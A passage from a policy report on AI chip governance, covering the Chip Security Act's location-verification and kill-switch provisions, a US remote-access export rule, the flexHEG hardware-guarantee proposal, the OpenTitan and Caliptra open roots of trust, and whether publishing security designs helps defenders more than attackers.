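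Those assessments would begin by the end of 2028 and continue annually for three more years. The Secretary would have to examine how each candidate mechanism affects performance, whether it adds vulnerabilities, how easily an owner could tamper with it, and how much it would cost to defeat at scale. These tests are sensible, but the amendment does not expressly require the same analysis for the first mechanisms, which customers would by then have used for a year. It also requires the Secretary to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity risks only when designing requirements for the later mechanisms.

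The Secretary could waive any of these requirements after finding that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, conflicted with national security, and could not be made workable by using other export-control powers against rival foreign chips. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

### What the wording on kill switches does

The Act's supporters rely heavily on one clause. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, argues that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, backdoors and spyware. The group's publication *The Chip Security Act* quotes the clause, which concerns mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing is the region locking described in section 1).

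But the clause is a rule of construction, meaning an instruction about how to read the rest of the Act. In the June amendment, it provides that nothing in the section may be construed "to direct the Secretary to" require a kill switch. The Act therefore does not oblige the Secretary to demand one, but it also does not ban kill switches or limit what a vendor may add to its own firmware. A court might well take the clause as evidence that Congress did not want the Secretary to use this Act to impose a kill switch. The clause gives little protection to an owner worried about Nvidia, or about a later government using a different law.

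Likewise, the Act does not direct the Secretary to mandate location verification that needs physical changes to a chip. So the first mechanisms will probably run on hardware that vendors have already designed, with keys they already control.

### Who would hold each point of control

The Secretary would choose the permitted methods for the mechanism, and the vendor would work out the details of the design. The Secretary would have to consult companies, academics and security experts, but no one would be required to publish a specification, source code or circuit design. The only passage on sharing technical information is a request for practices for sharing it "while protecting confidential intellectual property".

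A company that only fabricates chips, as TSMC does for Nvidia, may have no duties under the Act. The duties would fall on the vendor instead. The amendment contains no procedure for checking that a finished chip matches its design.

The amendment does not mention keys, so by default the vendor would continue to certify device keys and sign firmware. It also does not specify who runs the landmark servers or who has to trust them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. The total would be roughly $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which either a vendor or a government could easily afford.

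The vendor and the government would share control over *updates*. The Secretary could change the rules and later require further mechanisms, but would have to order the vendor to install them.

The government gains the most power over *data*. The Secretary could verify the owner and location of any covered chip abroad, keep a record of where each one is and who uses it, and require anyone involved in designing, selling or guarding the chips to supply the information. That power looks broad enough to cover the records in Fleet Intelligence. The CAIS Action Fund reassures critics that location data "stays with companies unless there's a problem to report". Commerce might choose to run the system that way, but the June text would allow much more. Rehman would make the record compulsory, partly because it could help to verify a future treaty.

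A clause borrowed from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 limits public disclosure of information the government collects. This protects customers' commercial secrets, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to find out how often the mechanism raises false alarms.

The Act provides for inspections of chips but does not require an independent *audit* of the mechanism itself. The Secretary would both choose the system and assess it, then report to Congress in unclassified form, with a classified annex if necessary. Outside experts could comment but would have no right to examine the firmware.

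The amendment also offers little to an owner whose chips fail a check by mistake. If the final rule requires reporting failures to BIS, it must take into account a "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism first. That would deal with a broken server or a misconfigured network. But the amendment adopts section 1762 of the 2018 law, which exempts decisions under that law from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions for judicial review. A company facing a civil penalty can get a hearing, but an owner whose supplier stopped selling to it after a failed check would have no procedure under the Act for contesting the result.

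### The arguments in Congress

The bill's supporters come from both parties and from groups that disagree about much else. FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group, lists four Republicans and four Democrats among the bill's leaders and original cosponsors in the House. Supporters agree that export controls mean little if nobody knows where the chips go. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that BIS "has no idea which chips they should be targeting" for investigation. Even rough location data would let BIS's small staff focus on suspicious cases.

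Supporters also argue that verification would make it safer to export more chips. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) presents the Act as a way to ship more chips to trustworthy buyers, and the June amendment calls for the Secretary to recommend looser controls for chips that carry the mechanisms. This would benefit honest customers in places such as Malaysia, who might otherwise be refused chips, but only if Commerce loosens the controls, which the amendment does not require.

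Trade associations had opposed the bill since July 2025. Transformer reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and others called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of feasibility and standards before any legislation. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, described the mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The quotation is from Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview Foster gave to MIT Technology Review.

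Foster gave a very different account. He said that when technical safeguards came up in discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". He is the only named witness, he said Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story. But other evidence supports his account. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". The Foundation for American Innovation says a small team of general software engineers built a working prototype on an H100 in a few weeks. Nvidia also now requires some customers to install a tool that reports locations.

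It is therefore hard to argue that a basic location check is infeasible. Calling it "untested" is fairer, since a prototype on one GPU is little evidence of how often a system covering millions of chips would flag honest owners. The associations also pointed out that many data centres have no outside network connection. As the CAIS Action Fund replies, inspections and company statements would cover those sites, but without the signal from the chip.

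The industry also worries that foreign buyers will distrust any American chip that reports on them and turn to suppliers such as Huawei, according to Transformer. The CAIS Action Fund answers that the software would be transparent and under the owner's control, unlike the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption device of the 1990s with secret algorithms and a built-in backdoor. Transparent software that the owner controls would deserve more trust, but the June amendment doesn't require either feature, so a vendor could comply with closed software.

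### Foster's plan for operating licences

Foster sees the Act as a first step. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which relays the same interview, he intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. The licence requirement revives the second aim of his original plan, which he acknowledged in 2025 would be harder to implement than location checks.

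A licensing law would also raise the stakes of choosing who runs the mechanism. A mistaken or malicious refusal could idle a data centre, whereas a wrong result under the Chip Security Act leads to questions, a report or a lost supplier, and the chip keeps working. Foster has not said publicly who would issue the licences or hold the key that signs them. The clause on kill switches would not prevent such a law, because it governs only how to read the Chip Security Act, and a later Congress could legislate differently.

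### The rule on remote access

A Chinese company can use chips that are outside China. To close this route, BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule on 15 November 2026, which took effect four days later. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Its main provision, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires companies to have a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain firms. These are firms with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

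The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Customers with American headquarters or an American parent can qualify for an exclusion, but the exporter then has to report the transaction.

A seller applying for a licence to ship chips to Malaysia has a stronger case if it can show that earlier shipments are still there, which location verification can do cheaply. The remote-access provision is harder to police, because if a Chinese firm rents properly licensed chips in Johor, the chips will pass every location check. The data centre's operator has to know who ultimately owns each customer, which a chip cannot detect, and how much computing that customer has used.

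A signed count of operations, the simplest kind of workload report, could support the second figure. It would be stronger evidence than the operator's billing records, because the operator earns money from the customer it is reporting on. But a Chinese firm could split its work among several shell companies and data centres, keeping each below the level that counts as significant. Catching that would require combining reports from competing operators, and whoever combined them would learn a great deal about the world's AI companies. A business can also try to meet the rule with contracts and identity checks alone, so the rule encourages workload meters but does not guarantee that businesses will use them.

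### Other governments

Neither the European Union nor the United Kingdom appears to have a comparable requirement for chips. The EU's AI Act comes closest. It requires developers to notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers do the counting and reporting themselves, with no role for the chips.

China also has no known equivalent, and its government has mostly worried about American mechanisms. Transformer reports that Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, apparently prompted in part by the tracking proposals. When Congress moved to add the three bills to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

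Foreign governments would still have to accept the American system. The June amendment requires the Secretary to explain how the rules apply in countries with privacy or data-localisation laws, and to be flexible where those laws demand it. But the Secretary has to consult only American departments and the public. A data centre in Germany could therefore run a mechanism that the US government selected and Nvidia signed, without the German government having a formal part in either decision.

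## What would an open mechanism look like, and what would it take to build?

The operator of that German data centre would have to trust both the US government and Nvidia. The most detailed proposal for reducing this dependence is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, an open-source addition to an AI chip that monitors the chip's work and can prove to outsiders that the chip has followed a rule. David Dalrymple developed the original concept, which the memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* set out in August 2024. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) then commissioned three reports. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) works through the engineering, and *International Security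 Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) covers uses between states.

Dalrymple's talk *flexHEG* (2025) starts from the requirement that the owner be able to trust the device. He contrasts this with the Intel Management Engine, a closed processor inside many Intel chips. Most compliance mechanisms keep the chip's owner from circumventing a rule. A flexHEG must also protect the owner from the mechanism itself, for example by having no hidden surveillance channel.

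### The guarantee processor and the enclosure

The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer that sits beside the AI chip and checks the chip's activity against the rules. The simplest version only takes measurements, such as the chip's power use. In the stronger version, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the processor, so it can block them as well as read them.

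The interlock also encrypts the data leaving each chip. Each guarantee processor generates a new key for its chip's outgoing data and shares the key only with the guarantee processors of approved chips, so no other chip can read the data. This lets the guarantee processor reliably identify which chips are working together and limit the group.

An interlock has to keep up with the chip's data traffic, which gets harder the closer the interlock sits to the chip. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its own memory, 900 gigabytes with neighbouring GPUs over Nvidia's NVLink connections, and 128 gigabytes over the link that leads to the wider network. An interlock on the slowest of these connections is the easiest to build but monitors the least data.

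The AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor all have to sit inside a secure enclosure, because otherwise the owner could simply remove the guarantee processor. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has opened it. That is enough for proving what a chip has done, provided that inspectors visit and the owner wants to avoid being caught. But an owner who no longer cares about being caught could break the seal and keep using the chip, so a rule about future use requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, which destroys the secret keys, and if necessary the chip, before an intruder can interfere with the hardware.

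One design embeds a fine mesh of conductors in the enclosure's walls and constantly measures its electrical properties, which change if a drill goes through. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. The enclosure could disable the chip by discharging large capacitors into it or permanently altering thousands of tiny circuit elements. Petrie and Aarne also consider nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to destroy the components underneath.

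Heat makes the enclosure difficult to build. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the walls have to let air or liquid through without leaving an opening for a probe. Maintenance is also difficult, because technicians can't repair a chip in a box that destroys its contents when opened. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training run for Llama 3, which used 16,000 H100s and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta traced most of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. A larger enclosure could hold spare chips, but an attacker who opened it would get many chips at once.

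Secure enclosures already exist for the small processors that protect banks' cryptographic keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four such devices, from IBM and Private Machines, held the top rating under the US standard FIPS 140, and nobody had publicly broken them. Petrie and Aarne still think a nation state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, but they can't estimate how much this would cost per chip, which matters more when the attacker needs thousands of chips.

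### Rules that can change

A flexHEG accepts new rules as signed firmware, much as today's chips do, but it can require signatures from any *k* of *n* named parties instead of one vendor. Changing a number within an agreed range might need fewer signatures than replacing the whole system. An update can also change the list of signers, so an owner's protection depends heavily on who holds the signing keys at the start.

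Owners might refuse an update that tightens the rules. This does little harm if a flexHEG only issues proofs, because each proof identifies the rules it was issued under and a verifier can reject proofs issued under old rules. To enforce new rules, the designers would combine the mechanism with an operating licence that specifies the oldest firmware version allowed. An owner could then delay the update only until the current licence expired.

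In Dalrymple's more ambitious original vision, the chip would enforce rules entirely by itself, report nothing to anyone, and permanently limit later rules so that no update could turn it into a surveillance device. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions, because someone would have to define "backdoor" or "phoning home" precisely enough for a chip to detect either, then write a layer of firmware that nobody could ever correct. They think the nearest practical substitute is a flexHEG that only proves claims and has no forced updates.

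### A limit on training compute, from start to finish

Suppose that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without permission. Petrie and Aarne describe how interlocks could enforce such a limit across many chips:

1. The operator turns each chip off for long enough to clear its memory, then on again. The interlock gives the new session a unique ID and sets its operation count to zero.
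2. As the chip works, the interlock counts its operations. It can use the chip's own performance counters, read the programs sent to the chip, or estimate from power use.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches a log. The log lists every session whose work could have influenced the data, with the count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new sessions to its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher count.
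5. When data arrives from outside the cluster, the interlock records the amount and a hash.
6. If the counts in the log add up to the limit, the interlock stops the chip. If the developer exports a finished model first, the guarantee processor signs a certificate for it.

The log keeps a separate entry for each session to avoid counting work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its answer back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log covering a million chips would be under 30 megabytes.

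The obvious way to cheat is to train a model almost to the limit, save it, and load it, disguised as training data, into a new run that starts from zero. The hashes are meant to prevent this. An auditor could inspect the outside data and confirm that people, not an earlier training run, produced it. Alternatively, the interlock could accept only data whose hash was recorded months earlier. With a three-month delay, a developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ operations in steps of 10²⁶ would need ten runs and would spend more than two years in total waiting between them.

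The guarantee processors combine their detailed records, which Petrie and colleagues call receipts, into a total. They then replace the total with a simpler statement, such as that a certain model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The developer can show outsiders a signed certificate of this statement. A verifier checks the signature and learns only that fact. The developer keeps the model, its training data, its design and the exact count private.

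That certificate doesn't show that the developer has no other, larger model. To show this, the developer would have to account for the full capacity of all its chips, including idle time, and the verifier would need to know how many chips there are. Petrie and colleagues accept that early flexHEGs would need occasional physical inspections and a register of owners and locations. These requirements would make the system considerably less private than the certificate alone suggests.

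Getting an accurate count is also difficult. If the interlock takes its figures from the AI chip's own counters, the count is only as trustworthy as the chip, whose design is closed. Petrie and Aarne would rather have the guarantee processor recalculate a random sample of the chip's results. They suggest giving it about 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's computing power, enough to double-check one of the GPU's 192 main processing units. The method counts only work that could have influenced the final data, so it may miss failed attempts that the developer threw away.

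A count of operations is one of the easier things to verify. To check whether a developer used a particular training technique, Petrie and Aarne propose that the developer declare each operation as the chip performs it. Guarantee processors would check these declarations and combine them into a record of the whole computation. At roughly 10 kilobytes a second per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would add a gigabyte to that record every second, more than any one guarantee processor could practically store. Nobody has this scheme working yet, and Petrie and Aarne recommend it as the main target for ambitious research.

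### Four ways to build it

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions to AI chips.

| Option | What it involves | Time | Main security weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A program on the server's ordinary processor keeps signed records | Relatively quick | Cannot stop a developer from running other software; weak against skilled attackers with physical access |
| Firmware | Processors already on the chip or board get new firmware | 2–4 years for a full system, if integration is easy | An attacker may bypass secure boot by disturbing the voltage at the right instant |
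| Retrofitted hardware | A new component goes into existing servers, inside an enclosure | 2–4 years, if integration is easy | Easier to disconnect from the AI chip or feed false readings |
| Integrated hardware | The vendor builds the guarantee processor into the AI chip or its board | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development | The smallest of the four, but outsiders may struggle to audit a deeply integrated design |

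The estimate for integrated hardware starts when a vendor begins work. It includes one to four years to add the mechanism to all leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier. The estimate of 2–4 years for the faster options ends at deployment, so the gap between the two estimates is smaller than the table suggests. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. No vendor is known to have started on integrated hardware. If one began in January 2027, older chips would stop being useful at the frontier between late 2030 and late 2034.

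Retrofitting and firmware differ most in who has to cooperate. Existing chips run only firmware signed by the vendor, so an outside team would need the vendor's help to use firmware. For such a team, Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network interface controller (NIC), the component that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Several companies make NICs, and Amazon already installs its own in Nvidia's servers.

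However, an interlock at the NIC would miss most of what the GPUs in an Nvidia NVL72 rack exchange with each other. The rack joins 72 Blackwell GPUs through NVLink, and only traffic to and from other racks passes through the NICs. The interlock might still be able to read parts of the GPUs' memory directly. One remedy is to enclose the whole rack and treat it as a single large chip, but this makes the maintenance problem worse.

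Petrie and Aarne outline a $10 million to $100 million programme for a version with a NIC interlock and a tamper-evident enclosure, but they don't price each option. They estimate 2 to 10 person-years for the enclosure, 12 to 44 for the guarantee processor, about 24 for recording computations and at least 14 for checking the records automatically. The total is roughly 50 to 90 person-years, excluding integration, which they regard as the main uncertainty. The programme would cost very little compared with a large AI data centre. Getting the companies that build and run the servers to cooperate is harder than finding the money.

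### What the designers want published

Petrie and colleagues want the flexHEG design to be fully open source. The device is meant to be a neutral third party between people who distrust each other, and none of them would accept a device that one side had built in secret. The essential parts to publish are the guarantee processor's design and the code that checks the rules. Outsiders could then look for hidden surveillance, deliberate flaws or a way to sabotage the chip, and compare the published files with physical scans of randomly chosen processors. Publication would also let several manufacturers build the same part.

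The design of a separate guarantee processor is far easier to publish than that of an AI chip, because the processor is small and simple and contains few of the circuits that make one vendor's chips faster than another's. An interlock can treat the AI chip as a black box, so the vendor could keep the chip's design secret.

Two other parts are less suited to openness. Makers of secure enclosures usually keep their methods secret, and IBM and Private Machines publish little about theirs. Software that infers what a chip is doing from patterns in its activity is also easier to fool once it is published, because a developer could adjust a forbidden workload until the software accepted it. The limit on operations is better suited to publication, because a developer who knows exactly how operations are counted still has to stay under the limit.

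### OpenTitan

Nobody has built a complete flexHEG, but two open projects already provide roots of trust, which a guarantee processor would need. One of them, OpenTitan, launched publicly in 2019 with Google's backing. lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, England, maintains it with a group of partners. The chip's logic, firmware, tests and documentation are public under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can manufacture or change the design.

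The first OpenTitan chip, made by Nuvoton, went on sale in Chromebook laptops in March 2026, according to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026). Google expected to put the chip into its data centres before the end of the year. Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation*, which covers lab tests the German research institute ran with Google and lowRISC, still lists data-centre use as coming soon. The Nuvoton chip sits separately on the circuit board, so it can check a server's firmware but can't monitor what happens inside an AI processor. Another version is built into a larger chip and is in production at Rivos, which designs data-centre chips, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan introduces new membership tiers and deliverables to accelerate deployment* (2026).

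lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026) announces a successor with stronger protection against memory errors, a common source of security flaws, and against future quantum computers. The partners expect to keep publishing the design through mid-2027. However, some internal project material and expertise are available only to companies that pay for the membership tiers lowRISC introduced in January 2026, and a company building its own chip would probably want that access.

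OpenTitan lets a new owner take control of the firmware. Google says the owner then no longer needs another party to co-sign updates and can set its own update schedule. This works well for a company protecting its servers, but it is awkward for compliance because an owner who can sign firmware can remove a rule. A verifier would notice the change the next time it requested attestation, but by then a chip meant to block forbidden work by itself would have lost that block. A flexHEG based on OpenTitan would need different update rules, even if it used the same circuits.

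### Caliptra

Caliptra is closer to AI chips because its designers made it to go inside them. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded the project in 2022. It provides identity and attestation for data-centre processors, GPUs, network cards and storage devices. The specification, logic and firmware are public under the Apache 2.0 licence. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a Microsoft blog post, says that the project publishes its test results and has independent firms check the design. Microsoft paid for one early outside review, NCC Group's *Caliptra Security Assessment* (2023).

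Anyone may contribute to Caliptra or build it into a product, but its four founding companies control the official version. A committee of the four decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to *Caliptra* (2025), a slide deck from CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts the code. Three founders can therefore overrule the fourth, and any two can block a change. The committee also decides who may use the Caliptra name. The licence lets outsiders publish a modified version, but they would still have to persuade chip companies to adopt it. No customer, government or independent body has a vote on the committee, so Caliptra's openness is narrow for a mechanism that might one day enforce public rules.

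The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification divides power over firmware more evenly than Nvidia's current arrangement. It calls for two signatures on an update, one from the manufacturer to show that the code is genuine and one from the owner to authorise it. An owner could therefore refuse an unwanted location lock, but couldn't install a fix that the manufacturer had rejected.

Operators may also soon gain some control over identity. CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes a new industry specification that lets data-centre operators and their tenants install their own identity certificates, independent of the vendor's, and expects Caliptra to adopt it. A device must still prove its existing identity when it requests a new certificate, so the vendor's original certificate will probably remain the starting point. The same announcement lists engineers from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google and Microsoft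 as speakers on version 2.2 and related topics at an October 2026 conference.

It is harder to say which AI chips contain Caliptra today. When the project began, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted that every data-centre chip from the four founders would contain it. CHIPS Alliance lists firm commitments for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server products, but doesn't link them to particular AI processors. Axiado has built Caliptra into a chip that manages and protects servers. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use the company's own root of trust instead.

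An AI chip has ample room for an open mechanism. According to Bryankel, the complete Caliptra subsystem has 1,640,145 logic gates. At about four transistors per gate, that is about 6.6 million transistors, not counting memory, compared with about 208 billion in a Blackwell GPU.

### What stays closed

Even if a chip's root of trust is open, some parts below and around it are closed. To turn published logic into a physical chip, engineers need the factory's process design kit, which contains files describing the transistors and the rules for arranging them. Manufacturers such as TSMC treat these files as trade secrets. A detailed layout would reveal some of those secrets, so OpenTitan and Caliptra publish their logic but not the layout of a modern finished chip.

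A few process design kits are fully open, but they are for old technology. bunnie studios, a hardware designer's blog, notes that a partnership between Google and eFabless covered only simpler chips with features of 90 to 180 nanometres, which the industry reached around the turn of the century. A guarantee processor made that way could be open down to its transistors, but it would have to be a separate chip and would struggle to handle the traffic of a modern AI server. By contrast, Quantum Zeitgeist's *How Pavona Composes Secure Silicon Aligned With FIPS 140-3 Standards* describes an open-source collection of chip designs with reference designs for TSMC's 3-nanometre process. In that case, the logic can be open while the process data stay secret.

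Chip companies also license ready-made circuit blocks from suppliers, who keep them confidential. Caliptra's specification leaves out the foundry's blocks, analogue circuits, physical protections and testing after manufacture. Each company that uses Caliptra has to supply its own memory, fuses and noise source. The noise source provides the randomness for making keys. If it is faulty or sabotaged and produces predictable numbers, an attacker may be able to guess the keys, however good the published logic is.

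Caliptra's specification excludes attacks in which somebody opens the chip's package. This suits cloud companies, which usually worry about outsiders, better than it suits export controls, because a smuggler owns the chip and has plenty of time alone with it. Using Caliptra against smugglers would still require the kind of physical protection in the flexHEG proposal.

The rest of the AI chip normally stays closed too. Petrie and Aarne report that Nvidia puts 10 to 40 small processor cores on each GPU, and that one group of these cores can access everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. An open root of trust could attest to the cores' firmware without revealing what that firmware does.

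Whether an open root of trust in an otherwise closed GPU is enough depends on the rule. For location verification, Petrie and colleagues say a chip only needs to prove its identity reliably, so it could be enough. The closed parts could delay a signed reply but couldn't forge one without the device key. A limit on training compute is much more demanding because the root of trust doesn't have access to the calculations. The verifier must either trust the closed chip's counters or put an open interlock on the data path. A mixed design could therefore provide open location checks long before open limits on training.

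### A vendor's objections

A vendor asked to adopt any of this would probably object first on intellectual property grounds. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that proprietary designs make it harder for vendors to help with integrated hardware. Their answer is the interlock, which requires little information about the chip it guards. Caliptra also shows that four competitors, including Nvidia, can share a root of trust without sharing their processors. The objection is stronger against another suggestion by Petrie and colleagues, that companies publish existing modules such as Nvidia's GPU System Processor, because that module is closely tied to the rest of the GPU.

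Performance is a more serious concern for an interlock than for a root of trust, which runs mostly while the chip starts. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would use the equivalent of about 3% of its computing power, compared with about 0.5% for traffic to the wider network and 11% for traffic to the chip's own memory. These are rough calculations, and dedicated circuits might do better. Petrie and Aarne suggest that buyers would tolerate 1–2% extra cost in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations demanded it and 20% with strong political support. By that guide, buyers would accept encryption of traffic to the wider network in ordinary circumstances, but encrypting memory traffic would need strong political support. These figures exclude the cost of enclosures and lost repairs, which nobody has measured.

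The vendor could also reasonably object to the delay. OpenTitan took more than six years to get from its public launch to a product in shops. Caliptra was faster, reaching version 1.0 in February 2024, but a finished design still has to go through a chip company's own development cycle. The June draft of the Chip Security Act would limit the first rule to techniques that are feasible when the Act passes, which would rule out a flexHEG (see section 3). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs "conceptual" and recommends developing operating licences and fixed sets in parallel. That only partly answers the objection, because a vendor-run system installed in 2027 may be hard to replace later.

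US export rules generally don't apply to unclassified technology that is already available to the public without restriction, although encryption code has some special conditions. The chips themselves stay controlled even if part of their design is public. The law can make partial openness harder than full publication, because showing confidential chip files to a foreign auditor may count as an export and need a licence, while downloading OpenTitan does not. A vendor might also worry that publishing a security design would hand controlled technology to China. That policy concern is weaker for a root of trust than for most of an AI chip, because knowing how a chip checks signatures does little to help a rival make a faster one.

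### Funding and prototypes

The flexHEG work so far is mostly designs on paper. Petrie and Aarne mention one working prototype, which takes detailed measurements of an AI chip's power use. It tests one source of evidence, but not the interlock, the enclosure or the shared control of updates. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, have worked on the software option, which uses existing processors' security features to keep a signed record of how a developer trained a model.

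ARIA paid for the flexHEG reports, but none of the later programmes described here aims to build a flexHEG, though some of their research could help a future one. ARIA's Scaling Trust programme, which it expected to launch in February 2026, concerns AI agents that negotiate and make agreements on people's behalf, with secure hardware as one of the foundations. ARIA has also funded smaller projects on what it calls "physical trust". ARIA's *Scaling Compute* describes a laboratory for testing new kinds of AI hardware, with partners working on areas such as optical computing.

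No funder appears to have announced a project on the scale Petrie and Aarne proposed. Supporters have tried to widen the idea's appeal. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that the technology would let the United States export AI chips more broadly while keeping detailed guarantees about their use. Companies have paid for OpenTitan and Caliptra because they need to protect their own servers. They have less reason to pay for an interlock that limits what they can train, so its funding will probably depend on governments or philanthropy until a law or a large customer requires it.

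## Does publishing a design make it more secure?

The flexHEG designers want to publish their work partly so that outsiders can find its flaws. A vendor could reply that attackers will find the same flaws and keep quiet about them. Both happen, so the question is which effect is larger, and whether the answer is the same for chips as for software.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Supporters of open designs often appeal to a rule that August Kerckhoffs published in 1883. It was one of his six requirements for military ciphers, and it said that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". In the modern version, the security of a cryptographic system must depend only on the choice of its keys, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs'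 Principle*).

The principle covers what designers should assume, and a vendor could follow it without publishing anything. It could build a chip that would stay secure even if every design file leaked, then keep the files secret. The claim that publication itself improves security is stronger. The programmer Eric Raymond summed it up in the slogan that many eyes make all bugs shallow, but it can be false when few people examine the design.

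Kerckhoffs also required that keys be easy to change. Petitcolas extends this to any secret: a system should have as few as possible, because each is a possible point of failure, and they should be easy to replace. Secrets in AI chips are hard to replace. If somebody extracts an H100's device key, Nvidia can't replace it, because it is stored in permanent fuses. A vendor that relies on a closed design has an even larger secret to protect. Engineers, contractors and factory staff all know parts of it, and the vendor can't change it in chips it has already sold.

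### Anderson's model

The best-known attempt to work out whom openness helps is Ross Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002). Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, started from a standard model of how software becomes more reliable. Testers find the common flaws first, so the flaws that remain are rarer and take longer to find. After *t* hours of testing, the rate at which people find new flaws is roughly

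*K* / *t*,

where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. Doubling the testing halves the rate.

Suppose that people without the source code take λ times as long to find each flaw. Then *t* hours of their testing achieve only as much as *t*/λ hours with the source. But an attacker without the source is also λ times slower, and finds flaws at a rate of

(1/λ) × *K* / (*t*/λ) = *K* / *t*.

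That is the same rate as if the source had been open from the beginning, because openness helps attackers and defenders equally, so λ cancels out.

This result depends on both sides having the same access. The table shows what happens when they don't, for a design where *K* is 10 and having the source makes people ten times as effective.

| Who has the source | Testing so far | Time for an attacker to find a new flaw |
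|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Neither testers nor attackers | 10,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Only the vendor's testers | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| The vendor's testers and an attacker who stole it | 10,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Everyone, after much more testing | 100,000 hours | 10,000 hours |

A vendor's own testers normally have the source. If the vendor in this example published its design after 10,000 hours of testing, an attacker would need only 1,000 hours instead of 10,000. Outsiders would have to contribute another 90,000 hours of testing to restore the original level of security. Publication therefore improves security only if it increases total testing more than tenfold.

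The factor of ten is only an illustration. Anderson's later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature software, which would lower the testing threshold to the same range. Anderson also points out that a popular product may have tens of thousands of outside testers, whose combined effort soon outweighs the vendor's even if they never see the source, and this would bring the result back towards equality. This argument probably applies less to a compliance mechanism, because ordinary customers run their workloads and seldom probe a location check.

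The table also shows why Kerckhoffs's assumption matters. Once an attacker has stolen the design, secrecy gives the vendor no advantage, and any extra honest testing that publication attracts is a gain. Secrecy is therefore most useful against weaker adversaries. A smuggler with a few hundred chips may never get Nvidia's design files, but a government that wants to defeat the mechanism on thousands of chips has the money to steal them, bribe someone who has them, or reverse-engineer the chip.

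### What upsets the balance

Anderson's result assumes that a system has many independent flaws, that people find them at random and that somebody fixes each one immediately. Real systems depart from these conditions, and he expected the departures to decide whether an open or a closed design is better in a particular case.

Some parts of a published system get much less attention than others. Volunteers mostly fix faults that annoy them. Anderson doubted that they would examine an obscure component, such as the Linux software for smart cards, as closely as an enemy government might. So publishing the design of a chip's location check does not mean that anyone competent will read it.

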